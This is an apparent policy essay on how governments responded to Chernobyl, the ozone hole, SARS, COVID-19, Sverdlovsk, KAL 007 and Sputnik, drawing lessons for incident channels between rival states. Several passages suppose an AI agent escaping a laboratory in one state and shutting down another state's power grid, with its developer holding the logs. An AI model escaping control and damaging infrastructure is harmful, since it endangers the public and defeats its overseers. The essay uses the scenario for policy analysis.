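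Three Mile Island contributed something to the later treaties by leading the IAEA to revise its emergency arrangements and work on guidelines for exchanging information. Soviet officials helped write the agency's 1984 guidelines on reporting accidents. The experts who drafted the notification convention in 1986 based it on those guidelines, which helps explain how they finished in four months. When reporters asked Blix what the new convention would have changed in April, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

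The IAEA's existence helps explain why governments responded quickly more than why they responded at all. The Option Space argues that without it, they would probably have failed to agree or taken years. The Soviet Union might have refused to attend a conference that Western governments called, and the West might have distrusted one that Moscow called. The Soviet Union did not belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and vetoes could block action in the UN Security Council. Both blocs belonged to the IAEA, and its staff could handle both the physics and the treaty drafting. Wilkinson and colleagues claim in their Chatham House paper that Cold War tensions had previously blocked binding conventions on nuclear safety. I doubt this in the case of notification, because East and West had already agreed on much of the substance in the guidelines before the disaster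 made them more willing to be bound by it.

Moscow's decision to disclose is harder to weigh, because it first admitted the accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Gorbachev could only choose how much to reveal afterwards, and he had good reasons to reveal more. Sponsoring a convention would make the country that had caused the disaster a leader in preventing the next one. In his letter to Blix, he also made Chernobyl look less exceptional by citing 152 emergencies worldwide in which nuclear plants had released radioactivity, and he asked governments to stop attempts to use accidents to "heighten tension and mistrust". Washington had been much more open about Three Mile Island in 1979, but that didn't produce a treaty. Disclosure probably mattered in 1986 because nobody could have negotiated a reporting system with a state that still denied having anything to report.

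Governments on both sides also wanted to save their nuclear industries. About 390 nuclear power plants were running worldwide, and many people who lived near them were frightened. At the September session, several delegations stressed that the agreements would strengthen public confidence in nuclear energy, which most of them considered essential to a modern economy. According to the IAEA's record, Italy's delegate said that world public opinion was demanding better guarantees. Blix told the press that there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's members. These governments gave up much less by signing a treaty with the Soviet Union than they would have by closing reactors. This shared interest may have helped bring about the agreements as much as concern for the victims did.

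Fukushima led to no new treaty, but it is a poor comparison with Chernobyl. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* gives an early estimate by the Japanese regulator that the plant released about 10% as much radioactive material into the air as Chernobyl, and the wind carried much of it out over the Pacific. By 2011, governments also already had the two conventions, which included a duty to warn. They could still have taken larger steps, such as compulsory inspection of one another's reactors, but they avoided these as they had in 1986.

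### A duty to warn

The most important part of the notification convention is its definition of an accident. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must notify affected states when one of its facilities releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It must do so "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then provide further details, including the assumed cause, the make-up of the release and the weather. Every party must keep a contact point open at all hours.

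The list of facilities and activities that trigger this duty omits nuclear weapons. It covers power stations, fuel plants, waste stores, transport, medical and industrial sources, and nuclear power supplies in space. It also covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on a plain reading includes reactors on warships, so the drafters did not exempt everything military. But if a bomber carrying a warhead crashed and scattered plutonium over a neighbouring country, the convention would not oblige the warhead's owner to report it. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list. After many governments objected to the gap, the five states with declared nuclear arsenals at the time (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) made a political pledge, outside the treaty, to disclose any weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

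Some delegations wanted more, including the Netherlands, which asked governments to voluntarily report every accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, even if no radiation seemed likely to leave the country. The conference referred such proposals to the agency's board for later discussion. Blix told reporters that the outcome was "the common denominator that was achievable today."

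Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet delegation, said that officials caused the delay in April because they did not understand the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would leave Soviet territory. If he was telling the truth, the threshold that survived would have allowed the same officials to conclude on the first day that the convention did not apply to them. Nobody outside the country can overrule such a judgement until the radiation arrives, as it did at Forsmark.

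Governments also kept several issues out of the agreements that followed Chernobyl. The notification convention sets no standards for building or running reactors and gives inspectors no right of entry. A state may share its information in confidence, refuse arbitration, or withdraw with a year's notice. The assistance convention mostly covers practical matters, such as legal immunity for foreign rescue workers and who pays for borrowed equipment. Moscow refused to consider paying Western countries for their losses, arguing that their restrictions on food had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed for settling liability.

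Five years later, GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that more than 70 of the IAEA's 112 members had adopted the conventions, but that older Soviet-designed reactors still had serious safety problems. Governments adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, after the Soviet Union broke up, but it relies on states reviewing one another's reports. The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

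Chernobyl may count as macrosecuritization, in which humanity is the thing to be saved. Gorbachev certainly tried to present the accident that way. He told Blix that its lessons "should serve mankind as a whole", and argued that if a peaceful reactor could do such harm, people should imagine what nuclear weapons would do. He then called for a ban on nuclear tests and the abolition of nuclear weapons. Washington backed his proposals on reactor safety, but answered his call for a summit on testing by complaining that Moscow had not yet let experts discuss the subject.

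States adopted only the technical part of Gorbachev's programme. The notification convention's stated purpose is to minimise radiological consequences across borders, and it never uses the words "humanity" or "mankind". I would therefore call the result a technical duty to warn, which governments accepted without agreeing that they faced a common threat to survival. The achievement was modest, but it shows that rivals can treat a disaster as a problem for regulators, as State A could treat its blackout. The US embassy in Moscow seems to have done so almost from the start. It copied its cable to the Department of Energy and asked for it to be sent to the Environmental Protection Agency, and its main comment on Gorbachev's four points concerned the IAEA's budget.

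### The ozone treaty began before the ozone hole

The dates don't fit the popular account of the ozone agreement as a response to a shock. *By Fighting the Ozone Hole, We Accidentally Saved Ourselves*, a magazine article by Besl, gives the usual version, in which British scientists raised the alarm in 1985, world leaders "swiftly assembled", and two years later they agreed to ban the chemicals responsible.

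| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which provides for research and further talks |
| May 1985 | British scientists publish the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole |
| September 1986 | A large coalition of American companies accepts international controls |
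| December 1986 | Formal negotiations on a protocol open |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | An international panel confirms that CFCs and related chemicals caused the hole |

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. Molina and Rowland worked out that, because CFCs are so stable, they drift intact through the lower atmosphere into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees chlorine. Two other scientists had already proposed that chlorine there would set off a chain reaction, destroying ozone for decades. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet rays that damage DNA and can cause cancer, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more harm to people, crops and sea life.

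Governments were already negotiating before anyone published evidence of an ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that the Vienna Convention contained no controls and that many people were disappointed with it. But two months before the British paper reporting the hole appeared, governments also gave the UN Environment Programme a mandate to start negotiating a protocol with controls, so the discovery did not influence the timetable for the Montreal talks. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the mandate with making quick action possible afterwards.

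The British team's balloon measurements at Halley Bay in Antarctica showed that ozone there in September and October had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s, but this did not settle the argument about CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told a Senate committee that most scientists during the talks regarded the hole as an anomaly that did not match the models of ozone loss and might have had natural causes (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick 2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the existing readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. Benedick described the treaty as preventive action against a theoretical danger rather than a response to a disaster.

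Benedick had a reason to tell the story this way, since he was speaking during the dispute over climate change and wanted to persuade senators that governments need not wait for proof. But the records of the negotiations support his claim that delegates did not formally consider the hole. The timing is also consistent with it, because preliminary results from the expedition that would explain the hole came out about two weeks after the signing.

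The delegates had seen the pictures, though. NASA turned its satellite readings into coloured maps showing a hole over the South Pole. The *New York Times* printed a version in November 1985, and television programmes in several countries showed animated ones. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international assessments of ozone, showed the images to negotiators and later told the sociologist Rainer Grundmann that they had made an important impression, especially on the Europeans. One delegate compared their effect to testimony that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it. Benedick is probably right about what counted as evidence in the talks, but probably too dismissive of what influenced the negotiators. The images plausibly made the protocol harder to oppose, though nobody can measure how much they strengthened it.

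Attribution mattered more once the treaty existed. The March 1988 panel found that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and that the models behind the protocol had predicted neither. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, which they had not agreed to do at Montreal, and the list of controlled chemicals later grew from eight to more than 90. Governments could make these changes fairly easily because the negotiators had provided for periodic expert reviews of the evidence and for adjustments to the controls.

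### Industry, substitutes and the missing culprit

The Option Space attributes much of the success at Montreal to substitutes for CFCs that already existed. It says the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable ones and so went from a powerful opponent of controls to a supporter. Benedick instead writes that the 1987 targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and that the chemical industry began its race for substitutes after the signing, because the treaty assured it that the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. The telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a product made from citrus fruit.

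Both accounts can be partly true, because CFCs had many uses. The United States had banned most CFC propellants in spray cans in the late 1970s, and its companies knew from experience that they could replace them at a bearable cost. They lacked that experience with refrigerators and electronics. "Available solutions", one of the five conditions for an agreement, therefore required only enough examples to convince negotiators that the remaining research was a reasonable risk.

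Divisions within industry also helped. An American coalition representing about 500 producers and users of CFCs accepted controls in September 1986. In Europe, companies such as Imperial Chemical Industries and Atochem resisted, and their executives often sat on official delegations. Benedick recalls finding an official European Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead. The British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the hole. The American chemical manufacturers' association funded it instead because its members wanted the uncertainty resolved. Falkner (2005), a study of business and the ozone treaty, assesses the argument that companies in favour of regulation are key to such agreements. The ozone case supports that argument, but companies did not decide everything. Late in the talks, opponents of controls inside the Reagan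 administration tried to reverse the American position, claiming among other things that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. They were ridiculed, and Reagan personally confirmed the policy of strong controls.

The dispute over ozone cut across Cold War alliances. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries were on one side, and the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union were on the other. An American president could not have blamed the hole on a foreign enemy without also blaming his allies and his own country, which produced and consumed more CFCs than any other. Until the 1970s nobody had suspected that the gases did any harm.

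Poorer countries did blame industrial economies, and they had good grounds for resentment, since those economies had released most of the gas. "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution," an Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks. But the parties could settle this kind of grievance with money and later deadlines. They created a fund to help poorer countries replace the chemicals, and developing countries accepted their own schedules for giving them up.

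### What an AI disaster would share with them

Chernobyl and the ozone hole have less in common than their frequent pairing suggests.

| | Chernobyl | Ozone hole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | Clear within days | Confirmed six months after the protocol |
| Intent | Plainly an accident | A side effect that nobody had foreseen |
| Military value | Great, but governments left weapons out of the treaty | Slight |
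| Prepared solutions | IAEA guidelines from 1984 | A UN mandate for talks and a few proven substitutes |

Governments cooperated over ozone while the cause was still in doubt, so clear attribution can't be a strict requirement. But scientists were asking whether a chemical or the weather had thinned the ozone, and neither answer would have revealed an enemy. When State A cannot tell who sent the agent into its grid, one possible answer is State B. The same degree of uncertainty would therefore be more dangerous after an AI disaster than it was with ozone.

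Other countries could also get evidence of the Chernobyl accident without Soviet permission. Radioactive dust blew to Sweden, where workers detected it with ordinary monitoring equipment, and anyone could check the Soviet account against measurements taken in other countries. An escaped AI agent might leave traces in the electricity companies' computers, but the best evidence about its origin and instructions would probably be in logs that the developer controls. A would need B's permission to read those logs, or would have to obtain them by spying, which B could cite as a hostile act.

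The closest match to Chernobyl in terms of intent would be an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in State B and does its worst damage there before spreading. B's leaders would be dealing with deaths in their own country, so A's leaders would find it hard to call the event an attack. In the grid case, however, State B has no blackout, and its claim that it lost control of the agent would sound much like the excuse of a government that had used the agent deliberately.

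Both precedents are weakest on the question of military value. Armed forces used CFCs, but no country could gain an advantage over an enemy by keeping them. In 1986 governments left nuclear weapons out of the rules they agreed after Chernobyl, which was fairly simple because a warhead and a power station are different objects. But the same AI model can find faults in a hospital's software for engineers to repair or for an intelligence service to exploit. A and B could still follow the 1986 approach and exempt military systems from a duty to warn. Their agreement would then exclude the systems each of them fears most, though it would still be worth something if the next accident came from a company.

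The solutions prepared for AI are less developed, and no AI body has the standing that the IAEA had in 1986. The think tank CNAS wants a central reporting system for AI incidents, but it would inform the US government, whereas the 1986 convention was meant to inform neighbouring countries. The nearest equivalent to that convention would be an incident channel between A and B, which would help most if the two governments agreed beforehand which events they must report. Industry support is also less likely than it was for the ozone agreement, because CFC makers could hope to sell a replacement, while a developer that has to withdraw its most capable agents may have nothing comparable to sell.

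AI could still share some of the helpful features. Its harms can cross borders as fallout did, and governments on both sides may want to rescue a valuable industry from public fear, as nuclear governments did in 1986. Much would depend on how soon B explained itself. Moscow did so only after Sweden detected the radiation, but the governments it had not told never had to wonder whether the explosion was deliberate. If B's government believed nobody could trace the agent, it might stay silent much longer, giving A's leaders time to settle on their own explanation.

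## When has blaming a rival hardened the response?

Chinese officials concealed the early spread of SARS in the winter of 2002–03 and of COVID-19 at the end of 2019. After SARS, the members of the World Health Organization agreed unanimously on stronger rules for reporting outbreaks. After COVID-19, Washington and Beijing accused each other of starting the pandemic, and the United States stayed out of the agreement that other governments negotiated. China was accused both times and at first behaved in much the same way, so blame alone can't explain why the two responses diverged.

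### SARS and the rules that followed

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. According to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, a case study based partly on interviews with Chinese health officials, the provincial government told Beijing about the outbreak only on 8 February 2003. Readers of ProMED-mail, an unofficial service for disease reports, heard of it two days later, one day before the WHO published anything. Beijing then obstructed WHO teams that wanted to enter the country and investigate. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, a study of such delays, attributes the silence to fear of the political and economic consequences, and puts the final toll at 8,422 cases and 916 deaths. (The WHO later lowered its own count of deaths to 774.)

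Foreigners did blame China. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then head of the WHO, said publicly that more openness at the start would have helped. But on 20 April the Chinese leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and officials revised the city's case count up about ninefold. The dismissals directed the anger at particular officials inside China and gave other governments something to welcome. Within a week, George W. Bush called Hu Jintao, China's new president, to offer help.

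By 2003, the International Health Regulations of 1969 required WHO members to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, governments often failed to report even those, and neighbours routinely responded to reports with excessive restrictions on trade and travel. The 2005 revision requires governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever the disease. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to confirm them, so a state gains less by hiding an outbreak. In return, governments must make their control measures no more restrictive than protecting health requires.

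None of these rules mentions China or requires it to admit fault. They resemble the duty to warn that followed Chernobyl. As in 1986, part of the work was already under way, since the WHO had begun revising the regulations in 1995 and SARS sped up the revision. *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma* (Wilson, McDougall and Upshur, 2005) adds that governments were also thinking of avian flu, which they expected to cause the next epidemic.

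Scholars disagree about how much changed. *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*, a comparison of China's responses to the three diseases, says the literature often treats SARS as a watershed in global health governance. *Declining Public Health Protections within Autocratic Regimes*, a highly critical commentary on China, quotes the political scientist Andrew Price-Smith's opposing view that SARS produced "only ephemeral change at the level of global governance". Events in Wuhan partly support him. In 2004 China had set up an internet system through which hospitals could report 37 diseases directly to national authorities, but press investigations later found that local officials had kept the first COVID-19 cases out of it. Still, imperfect rules can count as cooperation, and rival governments had agreed on these two years after one of them hid an epidemic from the rest.

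### How COVID-19 became an accusation

On 24 January 2020, the day after Wuhan went into lockdown, Donald Trump thanked China on Twitter for its "efforts and transparency". Police in Wuhan had already reprimanded doctors for warning their colleagues, and Chinese health officials had waited until 20 January to confirm publicly that the virus spread between people. Trump had reason to be generous, having signed a trade deal with China nine days earlier. By the middle of March, American schools were closing and he was calling the disease the "Chinese virus". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry had suggested that the US Army brought the virus to Wuhan.

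Scientists learned little in those seven weeks about where the virus came from. But by the end of that period, the virus had reached the United States in an election year, and Beijing had made an accusation of its own. This is fairly good evidence that a government can adopt a national-security framing without any progress on attribution.

The accusations soon hindered joint action. In late March the G7 foreign ministers issued no joint statement because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until July to back a global ceasefire because Washington and Beijing could not agree on whether the text should mention the WHO. Trump suspended American funding for the WHO in April and gave formal notice of withdrawal in July. The dispute also hurt third countries. Weeks after Australia proposed an independent inquiry into the origins of the virus, China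 imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley.

*Times We Do Not Choose*, a chapter from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, argues that rivalry between states normally overshadows even their anxiety about common threats, and that COVID-19 therefore provided "fuel for mutual suspicions and accusations". If this were always true, SARS should have done the same on a smaller scale.

### What differed between 2003 and 2020

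SARS killed nobody in the United States, whereas COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. A larger disaster gives governments more reason to cooperate, but it also leaves each leader with a larger failure to explain. Bush had no such failure to explain in 2003, but Trump did in 2020, and blaming China moved some of the responsibility abroad. He still got only a small rally in public support. His approval in Gallup's polls rose about five points to a peak of 49% in spring 2020, perhaps because the opposition kept criticizing him, unlike in September 2001.

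Relations between the United States and China had also worsened. In 2003 Washington wanted Beijing's help with North Korea and against terrorism, and few Americans regarded China as an equal. China's share of world output rose from 8.5% in 2009 to 16.5% in 2019, according to the PIR Center, while the American share stayed at about 24%. By 2020 the two countries had been fighting a trade war for nearly two years. American officials who already saw China as the main long-term threat readily saw the epidemic as part of that threat.

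Leaders' incentives differed in Beijing too. Hu Jintao had been president for only a month when he dismissed the officials responsible for the SARS cover-up, and he could present himself as the man who ended it. By 2020, Xi Jinping had been in power for seven years and had publicly taken personal charge of the fight against Covid-19, so admitting concealment would have reflected on him much more directly.

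The last difference is uncertainty about how the outbreak began. In May 2003 researchers found a close relative of the SARS virus in civets, small mammals on sale at markets in Guangdong, and few people seriously suggested any other source for the epidemic. A year later SARS did escape from a laboratory, the national virology institute in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. The authorities announced the cases, and the head of China's disease control centre eventually resigned. The United States did not treat the escape as a crisis. A proven laboratory accident in China caused less friction between the two countries than a suspected one did 16 years later, although the proven one was also far smaller.

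No comparable discovery settled the question for COVID-19. A joint mission of Chinese and international experts visited Wuhan in early 2021 and considered a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. The WHO then set up a panel of 27 independent experts, which reported in June 2025 that the available evidence suggests the virus passed to humans from animals. But WHO (2025) says every hypothesis remains open, because China has not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. State A would have the same problem getting the agent's logs.

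American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID. U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group, obtained a January 2025 memo through a lawsuit and described it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The memo lists the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy as leaning towards a laboratory origin, and four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council as leaning towards a natural one. The CIA had only just changed its position, with "low confidence" and no new intelligence, according to Klepper (2025) in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*.

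American leaders have spoken with much more certainty than that. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the pandemic's true origin. In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents with an ODNI statement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which also blames American officials. Anthony Fauci, a former government scientist, has denied misleading Congress or covering up the origins. Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion and that nobody had independently verified the documents.

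Washington's harder line had almost nothing to do with intent. In 2021 the American agencies judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, which left an accident or a natural infection. Washington hardened its position anyway, over concealment and possible negligence. A laboratory accident therefore doesn't protect a rival from a hardened response. State B could prove that it never meant to attack State A's grid and still face years of hostility for hiding the escape.

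The Option Space describes uncertainty about how COVID-19 began as a notable barrier to quick technical cooperation like that which followed Chernobyl. One reason is that the remedy depends on the cause. Governments should regulate the wildlife trade if the virus came from a market, whereas a leak would call for laboratory inspections. But several useful measures work in either case, and scientists did share genomes and develop vaccines very quickly. COVAX, the international scheme for distributing those vaccines fairly, fell short mainly because rich countries bought up supplies for their own citizens, which didn't depend on having a rival to blame.

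Nobody can say how much each of the four large differences contributed, because there are only two epidemics to compare. The timing of Trump's change of tone and the conduct of his successor, Joe Biden, both suggest that leaders' incentives mattered a good deal. Biden cancelled the withdrawal from the WHO on his first day in office, and his officials spent three years negotiating the Pandemic Agreement while the origin of the virus remained as disputed as before.

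### The Pandemic Agreement without the United States

Trump reversed that policy on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. His order began a new withdrawal from the WHO and, as Healthcare Digital's *How Will Trump’s WHO Departure Affect the US' Healthcare?* notes, ended American participation in the talks. The other members continued, and a committee approved the text on 19 May by 124 votes to none. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted it by consensus the next day. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* lists 11 abstentions in the committee, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. China and most of America's closest allies did not abstain. In July 2025 the United States also rejected amendments to the post-SARS health regulations.

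The American departure from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. The US health department's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* cites the organisation's handling of a pandemic "originating in Wuhan, China" as a reason. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) adds that the WHO had failed to show independence from the "inappropriate political influence of WHO member states". Money was also a motive, as the fact sheet objects to American dues averaging $111 million a year, with roughly $570 million more in voluntary contributions. According to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, the WHO replied that no withdrawal is complete while a member owes dues, and put the American debt at $278 million.

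The agreement is not yet in force. In May 2025 governments postponed their hardest dispute to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and treatments in return. They cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex (Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). They missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. After a ninth round of talks in November 2026, they reported "significant progress" and scheduled three more sessions for early 2027 (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)). The new target is the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

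This delay has little to do with blaming China. The quarrel over the annex is about who pays, and it is mostly between poorer countries, which want guaranteed supplies, and richer ones with large drug industries. Blame over COVID-19 helped to take one great power out of the arrangement, but it did not stop more than a hundred other governments from agreeing on a text.

### Sverdlovsk: an accident Moscow could not admit

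Both epidemics involved civilian health authorities. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), killing at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of a secret programme that Moscow ran in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

The outside world knew nothing for months, until a Russian émigré magazine in West Germany printed the first reports that winter. In March 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation and then made its suspicions public, while parties to the convention were meeting in Geneva to review it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and accused Washington of spreading slander to damage détente.

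The meat story lasted 12 years. Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and leading authority on biological weapons, found it plausible. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden their notes and tissue samples. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team then visited the city, mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979, and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

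Washington charged that the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk revealed a forbidden Soviet programme. Neither government ever described the deaths as an attack, because the victims were Soviet citizens. The Reagan administration routinely cited Sverdlovsk as evidence that Moscow cheated on arms control, and the Pentagon increased its spending on biological defence several times over in the early 1980s. The leak's effect is hard to isolate because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Carter had already shelved a nuclear arms treaty and restricted grain sales before he raised anthrax.

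The Biological Weapons Convention survived. In September 1986, the same month as the Chernobyl conventions, its members agreed to exchange data every year on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. Many states never sent the information, and the Soviet Union kept its programme running. The Soviet Union could not have explained Sverdlovsk honestly without admitting that it had broken the convention. Gorbachev could explain the Chernobyl fire, seven years later, without admitting to a crime.

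### Flight 007: hardening and cooperation from one event

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul via Alaska. All 269 people on board died, including a member of the US Congress. The airliner had strayed hundreds of kilometres off course, over the Kamchatka peninsula and then Sakhalin island, both of which had important military bases. An American reconnaissance plane had been flying near Kamchatka earlier that night.

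Within hours, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that a Soviet fighter had shot down the airliner, based on intercepted Soviet radio traffic. Moscow at first said only that an unidentified aircraft had entered its airspace and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 5 September, Reagan went on television to call the attack a "massacre" and a "crime against humanity", and said it had set the Soviet Union against the world. The next day, American diplomats played a recording of the pilot to the UN Security Council, and Moscow admitted that its fighter had "stopped" the flight. Soviet generals then claimed that the airliner had been spying for the United States.

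Everyone accepted that the pilot had fired on orders, but they disputed what his commanders believed he was firing at. American intelligence analysts concluded early on that Soviet air defence had probably mistaken the airliner for the reconnaissance plane, but the president's public account ruled out a mistake. A decade later, after Russia handed over the flight recorders, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was a spy plane and had not done enough to check. The pilot said in the 1990s that he had seen it was a civilian type but had not told ground controllers because they didn't ask.

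Reagan's measures were milder than his language. He closed the American offices of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, and broke off talks on transport and on opening new consulates. About a dozen other countries suspended flights to or from the Soviet Union for some weeks. But he kept a new grain agreement and sent his negotiators back to the arms talks in Geneva, although many conservatives wanted him to recall them. Congress approved a large defence budget that month, and supporters of new missiles could argue for them more easily. In late September the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said events had ended any illusion that the Reagan administration might improve. His delegates walked out of one set of nuclear talks in November, over American missiles that NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy.

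The same event also led to a change in the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation. In May 1984 a special assembly of ICAO unanimously adopted an amendment, Article 3 *bis*, that requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It also confirms that a state may order an intruding airliner to land, as Moscow said it had tried to do. Ratification was slow, and the article came into force only in 1998.

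In July 1985, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed to link their air traffic control centres at Anchorage, Khabarovsk and Tokyo, so that controllers could warn one another about a lost or unidentified airliner. The telephone line was working within about a year. It is a close historical counterpart to an incident channel, and rivals built it after a deliberate killing that one of them had called a massacre. Neither the line nor the rule required Moscow to accept the American version of events. If the Soviet Union had mistaken the airliner for a spy plane, as its defenders said, it too could expect to benefit from the line.

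### Sputnik: a hard response without a victim

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, harmed nobody and broke no rule. Both superpowers had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites for an international year of scientific research, and the Soviet Union did so first, on 4 October 1957. The launch was easy to attribute because the Soviet government boasted of it and amateurs could pick up the satellite's radio signal. The rocket caused the alarm, because it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet government had announced a successful test of the rocket in August, but many Westerners had not believed it.

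President Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". His advisers saw an advantage, since a Soviet satellite passing over other countries set a precedent for the American spy satellites then in development. Senators and newspapers were more alarmed. Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on missiles and satellites in November, and a leaked report by a government panel warned of growing Soviet strength. Eisenhower knew from secret spy flights that the American position was better than it looked, but he could not say how he knew. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by exaggerating how many missiles he had.

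In 1958 the United States created a military research agency, now called DARPA, and a civilian space agency, NASA. Congress approved about $1 billion for science, languages and other education through the National Defense Education Act, and the armed forces received more money for missiles. Some of this, such as the education funding, hardly counts as hardening because it threatened nobody. The missile programmes do count, and they continued after the supposed Soviet lead turned out not to exist.

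Cooperation was slower. In January 1958 Eisenhower proposed that both sides use space only for peaceful purposes, but Moscow tied the idea to the removal of American bases abroad. The two sides did not agree to a treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit until 1967. After Sputnik, diplomats had no shared accident to prevent, and the Soviet Union had no reason to restrain a technology in which it appeared to lead. American commentators drew a comparison to Sputnik in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model.

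### What separates hardening from cooperation

None of these cases exactly fits the simple thesis that a disaster traced to a rival hardens the response. The two worst fits are Sputnik, which hardened the response without being a disaster, and flight 007, a disaster traced to a rival that did little to harden it.

| Event | Known early on | Harder line | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS | A new disease that China had hidden | Little between the powers | Revised health regulations, 2005 |
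| COVID-19 | First cases in Wuhan, mechanism disputed | Mutual accusations, US exit from the WHO | Pandemic Agreement without the US, annex unfinished |
| Sverdlovsk | Anthrax near a suspected weapons site | Charges of treaty-breaking, more defence spending | Yearly data exchange from 1986, poorly observed |
| Flight 007 | A Soviet fighter had fired on an airliner | Flight bans, worse relations | Aviation rule in 1984, air traffic link in 1985 |
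| Sputnik | A Soviet rocket could reach orbit | Faster missile programmes | Little for a decade |

Intent mattered less than the thesis implies. The one deliberate killing led to a new rule and a new communications line, while an accident at Sverdlovsk and an unplanned pandemic led to years of accusation. A better guide is whether the accused government could accept a remedy without confessing to something worse. The Soviet Union could promise in 1984 not to attack airliners, and China could promise in 2005 to report outbreaks. But the Soviet Union could not explain Sverdlovsk without admitting it had broken a treaty.

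Events that display a rival's strength also tend to harden the response, whether or not they hurt anyone. Sputnik displayed Soviet strength openly, and Sverdlovsk did so by exposing a secret programme. SARS made China seem a less reliable neighbour but not a more dangerous opponent. An AI agent that shut down five national grids would be closer to Sputnik as a display of strength, even if the event embarrassed its developer as much as SARS embarrassed Guangdong's health officials.

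Leaders have more freedom than the thesis implies. Trump praised and then condemned China within two months. Eisenhower and Reagan both did less than their critics demanded, which fits the PIR Center's view that the public is often more hardline than leaders in an acute crisis. The response also depends heavily on how soon the facts come out. China corrected its SARS figures within about ten weeks of the first international reports, and American intercepts forced Moscow to admit within five days that it had shot down flight 007. The truth about Sverdlovsk took 13 years to emerge, and the origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved.

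The hostile responses came sooner than the cooperative ones. Accusations and flight bans came within days of the airliner's loss, but the ICAO rule took eight months and the air traffic link almost two years, so an assessment at the end of 1983 would have found only hardening.
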